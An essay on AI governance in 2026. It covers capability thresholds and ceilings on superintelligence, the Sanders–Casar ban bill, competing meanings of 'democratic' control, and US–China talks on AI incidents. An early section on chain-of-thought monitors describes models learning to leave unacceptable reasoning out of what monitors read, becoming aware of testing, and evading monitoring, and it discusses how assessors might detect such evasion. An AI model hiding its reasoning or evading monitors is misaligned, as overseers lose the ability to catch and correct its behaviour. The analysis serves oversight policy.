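Perplexity can't measure the ceiling, however, because it isn't a useful way to compare models with people. Redwood Research found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. By that standard AI surpassed people years ago, when it still couldn't do most of their jobs. So Altman and Brockman have suggested a measure for their thresholds but none for how far AI exceeds people.

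### Monitorability as the first test

Developers today rely heavily on *chain-of-thought monitors*. A reasoning model writes out its steps before it answers or acts, and a monitor, usually another AI model, reads them for signs of misbehaviour. This works only while the written steps reflect what the model is doing. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, it can learn to leave the unacceptable parts out. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to protect that reasoning from such pressure.

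Models are already getting harder to monitor. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, performs better than earlier models but is also better at avoiding monitoring. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them, and suggests a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of a milestone developers should have to reach.

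A company would need to show more than a high average detection rate, because a monitor that catches 99% of the actions testers plant could still miss every action by agents that had learned to write in a way it can't read. A monitor that caught only 1% of forbidden actions, but caught them at random, would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing all of 1,000 such actions, which would be adequate for detecting an attack like the one in July. Assessors should therefore look for a method of evasion that works repeatedly, and finding one reliable method should be enough to fail the company.

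The evidence would also have to come from models below the threshold, so regulators should let a company advance a little at a time and repeat the test at each stage.

### Amodei's thresholds

The idea of tying safeguards to capabilities predates these proposals. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with the developer delaying its work if necessary. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure consumers could not easily get it to do so. People can accept such a promise without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works similarly, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains.

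Amodei's fifth principle for legislation would let governments block the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without meeting the matching safety and security standards, according to Mynavi News. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the principle similarly.

| Proposal | Who sets the threshold | Who enforces it | What it leaves open |
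|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Shared standards, by an unnamed author; "society" decides how far AI may exceed people | Nobody named | Every figure, the role of governments, and what happens to a company that refuses |
| Pachocki, 22 November | Developers, through an industry standard | Developers, by keeping their commitment | The first limit, its date and the exact milestone for monitoring |
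| Amodei, 30 November | Presumably the law or a regulator | Public authorities, by blocking training or deployment | Which capabilities count, what safeguards each requires, and which agency decides |

Pachocki was more specific about enforcement in September, when, according to The Next Web, he wanted commitments like OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies to be widely mandated and enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Neither of OpenAI's November texts repeats this. A limit agreed among rival companies would also raise the antitrust problem, because the companies would be promising not to make a better product.

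Amodei's version is stronger because it lets an agency outside the company block a model. If a company's safeguards stopped 98% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon and the company considered this sufficient, it might go ahead under an industry commitment, whereas the agency could insist on 99.9% under Amodei's law. To block the model, the agency would only have to show that it had reached a listed capability and lacked a listed safeguard. That would be easier than showing that the model posed an "unacceptable risk", the standard in his second principle.

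Amodei doesn't propose a limit on how far AI may exceed people. Under his proposal, developers could keep making models more capable, provided safeguards kept pace. This fits his belief that people can build AI safely, and it is his clearest disagreement with Altman and Brockman.

The companies also prefer different measures. According to thezvi, Anthropic favours tests of specific capabilities but has not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. Capability tests give a regulator better grounds for blocking a model, but they find only the dangers somebody thought to test for. A fall in perplexity gives earlier warning but doesn't identify a specific danger. The sensible arrangement would be to let perplexity, or a large amount of later training, trigger a compulsory examination, and to use the capability and monitoring tests to decide whether to block the model. Altman and Brockman's wording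 allows this, since they want to use perplexity "alongside other evaluations".

### Could a perfectly aligned system be beyond control?

The case for a ceiling depends on one claim in the post, that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". If that claim is wrong, thresholds are enough.

There is a strong argument against limiting how far AI may exceed people. A perfectly aligned system does what people intend, and people intend to stay in control. It would therefore stop when told to, explain its plans as clearly as it could, and refuse tasks that would leave people unable to change their minds. People regularly direct specialists whose work they can't follow. The owner of a shipping company, for example, can decide where the ships go without understanding naval engineering. Vast ability alone doesn't take control away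 from people, since chess programs have been far better than any human for decades and nobody has lost control of anything to them. And if the system is aligned, a limit would mean that people die of diseases it could have cured.

One reply is that nobody could know that the system was perfectly aligned. This is a strong reason for caution, but it supports thresholds more than a ceiling, because the objection would no longer apply once people could reliably check a model's alignment, however much smarter than people the model was.

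A better defence of the claim is that people's intentions are often not fully formed. If a government asked such a system to reform the country's pensions, the system could devise ten workable plans, each of which most voters would support if they heard about its advantages first. Even without trying to choose for them, it would have to explain the plans in some order and leave out most of the detail. Any explanation it gave would largely determine the result, so it would be helping to form the intentions it was following.

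Civil servants and newspapers also influence decisions in this way, but other people can see what they left out and say so. Voters could ask a second AI system to criticise the first, which would help as long as they could judge the criticism. If they could follow neither system, they would just be choosing which one to trust.

This makes the premise plausible for public decisions, where the correct answer often depends on what people want. It is much less convincing for a cancer drug, because doctors can test whether the drug works without understanding how the system found it. A single ceiling on intelligence would restrict both uses equally. It would make more sense to limit what people may hand over to systems they can't understand, without capping how capable those systems are at problems with checkable answers. But one general-purpose model can serve both uses, so such a limit would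 have to govern how people use the model as well as how companies build it.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to ban superintelligence permanently. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as any system that shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

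Their press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, has a narrower first part, which requires the system to exceed human performance "across most domains". The difference matters because the broader wording could outlaw products that millions of people use. Today's frontier models arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks, and Brockman has said that people may eventually see GPT-6 Astra as the start of artificial general intelligence. Neither version specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

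The bill's enforcement is far more detailed than anything in the companies' proposals:

- Developers would have to pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set rules and procedures for reviewing models.
- After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).
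- The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as evading shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.
- People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.
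- The United States would seek agreements with other countries, and use tools such as export controls, to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

These penalties need a precise definition of what is banned. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, and a researcher facing 20 years in prison would argue that "most domains" is too vague. The sponsors compare the penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but a developer, unlike a physicist building a bomb, may not know that a model exceeds human performance until after training it. The department could fix much of this by publishing a list of tests and the scores that no model may exceed.

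The part of the definition about disempowering humanity is closer to what people fear but harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. Prosecutors would have to rely on its performance in simulations or at smaller tasks.

Some company employees support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future". According to MeriTalk, Sanders's office argues that the companies have said they would halt or pause if their technology became too difficult to operate safely, but have done nothing meaningful to back this up. This criticism is weaker now that OpenAI has paused some of its work and Anthropic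 has delayed its next pretraining run from November to January.

The bill's opponents have the votes to defeat it. The Los Angeles Times thought it unlikely to pass a Congress with Republican majorities, and Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". The executives have not moved towards a ban either. Altman and Brockman consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and Amodei's objections to a pause apply even more to a permanent ban. His most serious objection concerns authoritarian states. The bill would bind American companies at once but could only instruct the government to seek the same from China. If the talks failed, the United States would have given up its lead without preventing the danger.

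The sponsors could answer that the United States would lose little by not building a superintelligence, because one that nobody can control would not benefit whoever built it first. That argument holds if control is impossible, but if control is only difficult, a rival might achieve it while the ban kept Americans from trying.

A later Congress could also repeal the "permanent" ban. In practice, both the bill and OpenAI's ceiling would stop developers at some level until somebody decided to let them continue. Under the bill, that would take a vote in Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Under OpenAI's proposal, whoever writes the standard would decide.

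## Who should decide, and what "democratic" means

Altman says OpenAI should not decide alone how far AI may go. He told the Security Council in September that AI could not be democratic if "labs in San Francisco alone" made the most important decisions, Hürriyet Daily News reported. According to IT之家, he added that companies cannot replace the democratic process. In November he and Brockman made the same point about their proposed ceiling. They wrote that the laboratories building superintelligence should not decide alone how far it may exceed human intelligence, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026).

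Few people would disagree with this, partly because it is so vague. The word "alone" still allows the laboratories a share of the decision, and the companies use "democratic" in at least four senses in their statements.

### Elections, assemblies, alliances and access

"Democratic" ordinarily means that elected governments decide. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) uses the word this way. Amodei's principles for legislation rest on the same idea. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him warning against relying entirely on technology companies to regulate themselves.

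In *public deliberation*, ordinary people study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. Organisers often pick them by lot so that the group resembles the population. OpenAI and Anthropic experimented with public input in 2023.

The third meaning is *cooperation among democratic countries*. In its programme for foreign governments, OpenAI aimed to build an international coalition "to promote U.S.-built democratic AI". OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) contrasts this with an "autocratic version" from China. Amodei's coalition, which would start with democracies, also fits this meaning. This usage describes where the AI comes from more than who controls it. OpenAI's first partner in the programme was the United Arab Emirates, whose people cannot vote their rulers out.

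Finally, "democratic" can mean *wide access*. In April 2026 OpenAI opened its most capable cybersecurity models to vetted agencies at every level of American government. Gold (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, spoke of the need to "democratize" cyber defence. At the time, Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model within a small consortium because it considered controlled access safer.

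| Meaning | Who decides | Who uses it | Who has no say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected governments | Legislators and the officials they oversee | OpenAI and Anthropic | Everyone outside the country |
| Public deliberation | A sample of the public, usually as advisers | Both companies, for how models behave | Anyone the organisers don't invite |
| Cooperation among democracies | The member governments | Both companies, on relations with China | People in countries outside the group |
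| Wide access | The developer, then each user | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Non-users, on what others do with AI |

These meanings conflict in practice. In June, an elected government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, which was democratic in the ordinary sense but went against the idea of democracy as wide access. An alliance of democracies could also withhold chips from a country whose people had no vote on the decision.

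The most common confusion is between having access to AI and having a say over it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* lists democratising the benefits of AI companies separately from democratising their governance. A town council that gets a better tool for finding security flaws benefits from AI but gains no influence over how OpenAI trains its next model. OpenAI often puts the two together. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Posts Five-Principle Framework for AGI, Altman Concedes Bigger Role* reports that OpenAI put "democratization" first in its April principles and promised to keep decisions about AI subject to democratic processes. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* also calls for working through democratic institutions and broadening access in the same sentence. Both are worth having, but OpenAI can provide access by selling more subscriptions, whereas giving the public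 a say in its decisions would reduce its freedom.

### Clark's argument about corporate power

Jack Clark of Anthropic argued at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, that an elected government can't decide well if it depends on AI companies for its facts. *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, the published text of his speech, starts from the fact that companies have the computers, data and money needed to build the most capable systems. Clark asked the Council to think of AI as a form of labour that keeps getting cheaper and more capable, and that only companies are developing. He said that anyone who can sell a substitute for human work gains political influence. He concluded that governments had to build their own expertise, and that the whole of society should share in developing powerful AI.

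His more modest, practical proposal was that governments invest in ways of testing AI systems. There were no agreed standards for testing frontier models for misuse, discrimination or safety, which gave companies an information advantage over the governments trying to regulate them. He said that societies test people before trusting them with critical jobs in the emergency services or the army, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently. He warned that without good measurements, the industry might capture its regulators.

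Testing would reduce the information advantage but have little effect on the political influence. A finance ministry that replaced its analysts with a model would still depend on the company that sold the model, however thoroughly the ministry had tested it. Clark himself acknowledged in his introduction that if people solved safety but not the concentration of power, society might become so unstable that solving safety would not mean much. Amodei's four requests to the Council in 2026 included better tests but no measure against corporate power.

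### OpenAI's series on democratic governance

OpenAI published the first part of its series "Democratic governance of frontier AI" on 2 June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this was a day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI wanted Congress to build on existing state laws, strengthen CAISI (the federal testing institute) and prepare society for attacks that use AI.

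In the full blueprint, OpenAI divides the work as follows:

- Developers assess severe risks, publish their safety frameworks and explain why any remaining risks are acceptable.
- Independent auditors check once a year that large developers follow the rules.
- Assessors certified by CAISI periodically examine progress towards recursive self-improvement and the use of powerful models inside the companies.
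- CAISI tests the most capable models before release and recommends safeguards.
- The developer decides whether to release the model, and publishes the findings and its response to them.

This would give elected politicians much better information. But OpenAI also wrote that democratic processes should settle the pace of AI development, and the blueprint contains no procedure for doing so. If CAISI found that a model was too dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to stop the release. One could defend leaving that decision to Congress because its members, unlike CAISI's staff, face voters. But Congress usually can't act within weeks, so it would do better to decide in advance what should happen after such a finding.

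OpenAI wrote that decisions about pace should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". An agreement among five laboratories would meet that condition, even though voters would have no part in it.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* followed on 21 October and is mostly about cybersecurity. OpenAI argues that AI can give defenders an advantage over attackers for a short period. In the accompanying text, it asks governments to require developers, the services that run models, the organisations that offer them to customers, and users to secure the systems they control. It also names a third theme, "pacing the frontier", which would combine collective action by the laboratories with government measures that change their incentives and help monitor them, and promises concrete proposals on this "soon".

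A third part had apparently not appeared by early December. The closest thing is Altman and Brockman's November post, which relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no specific role, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The newspaper considers this the main difference from Amodei's plan, which relies on the law. OpenAI may still fill the gap, but for now its account of democratic control is least specific about pace, where control would require the company to give up the most.

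### When the elected government wants to go faster

The companies' appeal to elected governments is awkward when those governments disagree with them. Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" in AI, The Journal reported. If elected leaders should set the pace of AI development, he could reasonably say that he has already done so.

One could reply that he does not speak for the public on this subject. In a Gallup survey of about 3,000 American adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. The survey is good evidence that Americans don't want speed regardless of the risks. But it predates the events of 2026, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned falling behind China. It also doesn't show which rules a government should adopt. And a company that overruled a president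 because of a poll would be choosing which voters to listen to.

A better reply is that a law allowing companies to go fast does not oblige them to. If OpenAI delays a model because it doubts its own safeguards, it breaks no law and imposes no new danger on anyone. A company that went faster than the law allowed would expose people to a risk their representatives had rejected. So each company can be more careful than the government requires without claiming any right to govern.

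This defence weakens when all the leading companies slow down together. They would then be setting the pace for the whole country, and patients waiting for a new drug could not turn to a faster competitor. That is a good democratic reason, apart from antitrust law, to put a joint slowdown into legislation. The companies would then have to persuade a government that may not agree with them, either openly, by publishing evidence, or through lobbying. *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* (Nemitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft spent millions on lobbying in Washington in the first nine months of 2025.

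An elected government also includes legislatures, courts and inspectors general, which can restrain an administration that takes too many risks if they understand what it is doing. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) announced an initiative to give such bodies the expertise and tools to oversee the government's use of AI. They need this help, but they should also get it from others, because OpenAI sells AI to governments.

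### What happened when the companies asked the public

In May 2023, OpenAI's founders wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds and default behaviour of AI systems, and admitted they didn't know how to arrange this. OpenAI then offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments through a programme called "Democratic inputs to AI", which drew nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries. The ten winning teams tested methods such as online discussions with AI moderators, and one team had groups of Americans work out rules for when a model should give medical advice.

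OpenAI said at the start that the results would not be binding. In January 2024 it announced a team to collect public input and build it into its models. It adopted none of the ten methods as a standing procedure for its decisions.

In its experiment "Collective Constitutional AI", Anthropic went further in one respect by training a model on the results. Anthropic normally trains Claude with a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023, it and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what the principles should be. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online tool where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution. About half of this public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, but it put more weight on objectivity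 and on access for people with disabilities.

The model trained on the public's constitution did about as well on language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias in a standard test of social stereotypes. Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products, but in 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, in which the public had cast more than 38,000 votes, to the constitution for Claude 3, which millions of people used. The principle was about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

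OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge answers from its models, and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how the models should behave. The two mostly agreed, and OpenAI changed some of the passages where they did not. In April 2026, it proposed "mechanisms for public input" in a paper on industrial policy and offered research grants of up to $100,000, according to Salvaggio's *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (2026).

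All the completed exercises were about how a model should talk to people. The companies did not ask participants whether OpenAI or Anthropic should train a more capable model, how much risk was acceptable, or how fast to go. They also chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. The exercises are valuable market research and probably make the products fairer, but they have little to do with the decisions Altman described at the UN.

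### A world assembly, and countries with no vote

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argue that the public should decide the pace of frontier AI. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

Landemore and Tang see the race as a *stag hunt*, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their places. Each company would slow down if it trusted the others to do so, as would the United States and China. More trust could therefore slow both races without a world government. But they argue that evaluators whom the laboratories bring in, and who apply the laboratories' own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a rival government. They want a witness whom every party finds credible.

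The assembly would also give a voice to countries that have no frontier companies. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so even if Congress followed American opinion perfectly, the other 96% would have no vote on the risks American companies take. If a Kenyan hospital lost its records to a runaway agent, for example, Kenyans could not vote anyone responsible out of office.

If seats were proportional to world population, an assembly of 100 people would have about 4 Americans, 17 Chinese and 18 Indians. Congress would not let such a body bind American companies, and Beijing seems unlikely to let 17 randomly chosen citizens speak freely about Chinese AI. The assembly could therefore only advise, and even its advice might not be credible if the Chinese members could not speak freely.

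National citizens' assemblies have had most influence when an official decision followed. In Ireland, 99 randomly selected citizens and a chair recommended in 2017 that the country liberalise its abortion law, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a citizens' convention's climate proposals "without filter", but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. A world assembly on AI would have no referendum or parliament to send its conclusions to. The Security Council or a group of governments could at least promise in advance to answer each recommendation publicly.

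Countries without frontier companies still have some power. They can decide which models their hospitals and ministries use, and many of them together form a market that no developer would want to lose. They could use this power to demand incident reports, or to have their experts included when the institutes set severity levels. This would give them less influence than a vote, but they could start without waiting for the United States or China.

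### Questions that voters cannot easily judge

Altman wants society to decide how much smarter than people AI may become. If a government asked voters to choose between a log-perplexity of 0.70 and 0.68, hardly any could answer sensibly, but that doesn't mean experts should decide. The choice involves both a technical question about what a model at 0.68 is likely to do and a value judgment about which risks are worth taking for which benefits. Researchers know more about the technical question, but that gives them no special authority over the value judgment.

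Nuclear regulation separates the choice of acceptable risk from the engineering reasonably well. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident of any kind. A person with no training in physics can argue about whether that is too much. Engineers then work out what the goal requires of pipes and pumps. The commissioners were appointed, not elected, but they expressed the goal in terms that the public and Congress could challenge.

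Engineers can't yet do their part for AI, because no accepted method can calculate the probability that people will lose control of a model. Voters or an assembly could still say whether they would wait two more years for new medicines so that researchers could study the models longer, or whether a company should go ahead when its own monitors no longer work reliably. Experts would turn the answers into tests, and would have to publish their assumptions so that others could see where they had made value judgements. Clark's argument for public testing also applies, because a government that can't run the tests can't tell whether the experts have done what it asked.

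### Delangue's case for open models

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face puts less weight on who makes the central decisions than on how many people can build and inspect AI for themselves. He told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2023 that open models let outsiders hold companies accountable and let many small firms share in the economic gains. He extended the argument to security when he warned the Security Council about unequal access. Hugging Face makes its money from open models, but it had also just been harmed by someone else's closed models.

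Saxe (2026) gives a fuller version of the security argument in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers and have more computing power. They also control the software under attack and can use AI to check it before release. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so better AI adds less to what they can do.

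These points mostly support giving defenders access to good models, which a developer can do with a closed model while watching for abuse. Saxe accepts that attackers can remove an open model's safety training and then train it further for attacks. The best argument for openness is independence. When the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models in June, a Canadian bank using a downloaded model would have kept its access. For countries without frontier companies, an open model may be the only capable AI that no foreign government can take away.

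The usual reply is that nobody can recall an open release. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix the flaw or switch the model off the same day, but copies of an open model stay on thousands of computers. Open releases can also weaken another company's precautions. OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI had limited its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders, and that other companies then released open models only a few months behind.

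Open release therefore spreads power to millions of users, but it also lets a single developer make a choice for everyone that no later election can reverse. That choice matters little if the model only summarises documents, but a great deal if it could help someone make a pathogen. A sensible rule would let developers publish most models freely, but require any model near the frontier to be independently tested first with its removable safeguards taken off. The test would have to allow for improvements that others might make later. Other countries would need the same rule, because a developer anywhere could publish a similar model, and Americans would have no vote on that either.

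## How governments have answered

Most of the companies' proposals depend on governments, and by early December 2026 governments had done much less than the companies asked. The United States rejected any global regulator but agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents. China, Britain and France wanted stronger rules but had not agreed on who should write them. The European Union already had binding rules for frontier models, but these leave out some of the executives' greatest concerns.

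### The United States

On 22 September, a day before the executives spoke, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, Arab News reported. He said that America was far ahead of China and would stay there, and that he would not stifle AI, which he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. The department can prosecute a company after its AI agents have broken into someone's computers, but it doesn't test models beforehand.

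Trump's point about China is a fair objection to a regulator that limits capabilities, because the leading country would lose most, but a weak objection to shared tests or incident reports, which require it to give up very little. A lead over China also doesn't protect Americans from American models, as Hugging Face's experience in July showed.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, was less sweeping in the Security Council the next day. He opposed a global regulatory body and urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions and focus international cooperation on sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). A year earlier he had told the Council that Washington "totally" rejected attempts to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*.

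Kratsios's position rules out the inspectorate that OpenAI's founders wanted in 2023, but it leaves plenty of room for the shared tests that OpenAI proposed in September 2026. The US government most forcefully rejected an idea that the companies had mostly stopped proposing. The US and OpenAI positions still differ because anyone can ignore a "best practice", whereas OpenAI wants agreed definitions and reporting thresholds that a law could later use.

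Trump's language changed in November, at least when he spoke about China. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he again opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But on 20 November he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails", because superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. The two positions are consistent if Trump objects to many countries constraining America but not to a deal he makes himself. In that case, the companies are more likely to get a bilateral agreement from him than a multilateral one.

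### The White House accord

On 29 September, six days after the Council meeting, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

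The accord's terms resemble the rules for company accounting. After the Enron scandal, Congress required large American companies to maintain internal controls over their accounts, have outside auditors examine them and put a board committee in charge of the auditors. Chief executives must also certify the accounts, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The accord sets up a similar arrangement without the penalties. It also lacks anything like accounting standards, so an auditor of an AI company has no agreed definition of an adequate safeguard and can confirm little more than that the company follows its own rules.

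Even that would have some value, since none of OpenAI's four pilot assessments covers it. But a company can leave the accord if it finds it inconvenient, and the accord does not bind developers that never signed.

### Congress after the elections

Trump's party lost ground in the November midterm elections. KJZZ reports that voters from both parties opposed the unlimited growth of data centres, which has drawn complaints about noise and pollution. Trump responded by telling communities to make the companies pay, but not to shut the data centres off. Politicians who win votes by opposing data centres do not necessarily want to regulate the AI models that run in them, so the elections are weak evidence of demand for rules on loss of control.

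Some members of Congress do want such rules. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said this "can't wait until 2027", VOA reports. Congress will almost certainly not pass either measure before then. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January, including the Sanders–Casar bill, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

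A modest law has better prospects than a ban. OpenAI and Anthropic both support compulsory testing by the federal government, and Trump could present a testing law as a matter of national security. A duty to report serious incidents would also help his diplomacy, since the United States can't reliably warn China about an incident that an American company hasn't reported. Disagreement over whether to override state laws could still block either measure, because some members of Congress would refuse to vote for a federal law without an override and others would reject one that included it.

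### China

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called in the Council for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The next day, Xi told Trump that their countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that, according to the Chinese account of the talks, the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

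China was using the phrase in Xi's remark before Altman and Amodei took it to the Council, so the remark may not be the endorsement of them that it sounds like. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, called on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, promoted the initiative in the Council in September 2025 and said the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

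China shares the executives' stated aim but rejects the leadership they propose. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 28 September that the UN should have the central role in a fairer system of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In July 2025 China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. The state-run China Daily took a similar line on the American debate about pacing, objecting that a global framework without China was not quite global.

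Beijing has good practical reasons to prefer the UN. It has a veto in the Security Council and many friends in the General Assembly, whereas it would have no vote in Amodei's coalition of democracies and little influence in Altman's US-led forum. It can also offer open-source AI to the countries that such clubs might leave out, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world this way. An international rule that required tests before anyone published a frontier model would hinder that effort.

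The Chinese state has the legal means to stop a model's release at home. Since August 2023, companies have generally had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. But the assessments deal largely with content, including political content, so they reveal little about whether the state tests for loss of control. Neither Fu nor Xi is reported to have offered to let foreigners check.

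### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The agreement on AI incidents grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. South China Morning Post (2026) reported that he and Xi decided during the visit that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI. Their officials discussed AI in September as part of trade consultations, and the Chinese side called the exchanges candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg calls this the countries' first AI dialogue, though Biden administration officials had met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

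At the September summit in Washington, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two official texts, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. Trump claimed that Xi liked the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", which stops short of adopting the term.

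The accounts differ more on the November meeting in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports only that Xi wanted closer coordination on safety risks and wanted AI to always remain under human control.

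| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| Military use | No major operation without a human involved | AI must always remain under human control |
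| Further rules | "Joint guardrails", without details | Stronger communication and coordination |

The military agreement would be a real achievement if both sides applied it, but it is unwritten, so they could later disagree about what they promised. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do. An officer who approves every strike a machine suggests could comply with the agreement as stated. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that China's army has tried to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and waiting for a human slows decisions.

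#### What would set off an alert

Neither government has published a threshold for using the incident channel. Arab News reported that before the summit the two sides had discussed covering incidents that "rise to a national security level", a standard that leaves almost everything to judgement. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

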